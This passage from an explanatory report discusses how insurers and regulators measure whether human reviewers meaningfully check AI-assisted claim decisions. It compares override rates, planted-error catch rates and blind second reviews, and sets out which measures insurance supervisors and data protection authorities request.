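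Targets can make any of these figures unreliable. If managers want an override rate of 5%, handlers can reach it by changing estimates by €10. If they want a catch rate of 95%, whoever designs the test has a reason to plant easier errors. Monitoring may also discourage reviewers from overriding the system, as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns. Its example is Poland's public employment service, which used an algorithm to sort job seekers. A handbook told staff that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them not to correct profiles because the ministry would check. Staff rarely went against the algorithm.

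An insurer can reduce these problems by having a team outside the claims department design the tests, and by using the results first to improve the page, the workload or the instructions. It can't promise reviewers that their results will never count against them, since someone who still misses most planted errors after training should not be deciding refusals.

### Which measures supervisors ask for

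Insurance supervisors have asked for the least informative measure and few of the others. The table includes rules, suggestions and optional questionnaires. "None known" means that no insurance supervisor appears to have published a request for that measure.

| Measure | Insurance supervisors | Data protection authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | NAIC examiners should consider it, along with escalation rates, under version 7.0 of the Supplement | EDPS checklist; Dutch draft, as a starting point |
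| Review time by type of case | None known; the NAIC asks about high volumes and staff cuts | Dutch draft asks about time and daily caseloads |
| Outcomes by customer group | IAIS suggests fairness dashboards | EDPS suggests sampling that can detect differences between groups |
| Planted-error tests | None known | EDPS checklist; Dutch draft |
| Blind second review | None known | EDPS checklist, for decisions with a high impact |
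| Accuracy without the AI | None known | EDPS checklist and Dutch draft suggest having staff decide some cases unaided |

The data protection column contains no binding rules either. The EDPS wrote its checklist to help EU institutions assess themselves, not as a formal test of compliance. The Dutch authority announced its finished guidance in July 2025 in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). In Britain, the ICO's guidance on human review calls for logs of overrides with reasons, reports to senior management and procedures for reviewing decisions again, according to the blog post *When Human Review Becomes Audit Theater* (2026).

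Insurance supervisors have gone into more detail on testing the software than on testing its reviewers. The IAIS lists trials on unseen data, on rare cases, under heavy workloads and with deliberately invalid inputs. These would help an insurer estimate *e*, but a system can pass them all even if its reviewers approve everything. The IAIS does not suggest a comparable test of the reviewers, even though it lets human oversight compensate for systems that nobody can fully explain.

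The NAIC does not limit its examiners to override and escalation rates, so an insurer asked whether its review works could still offer better evidence by reporting the share of planted errors its reviewers catch. The EDPS has called for standard measures of oversight, which would make these catch rates comparable between companies. For now, each insurer would choose its own errors, so a catch rate of 95% at one company might reflect less careful review than 80% at another. No insurer appears to have published a catch rate for its claims reviewers.
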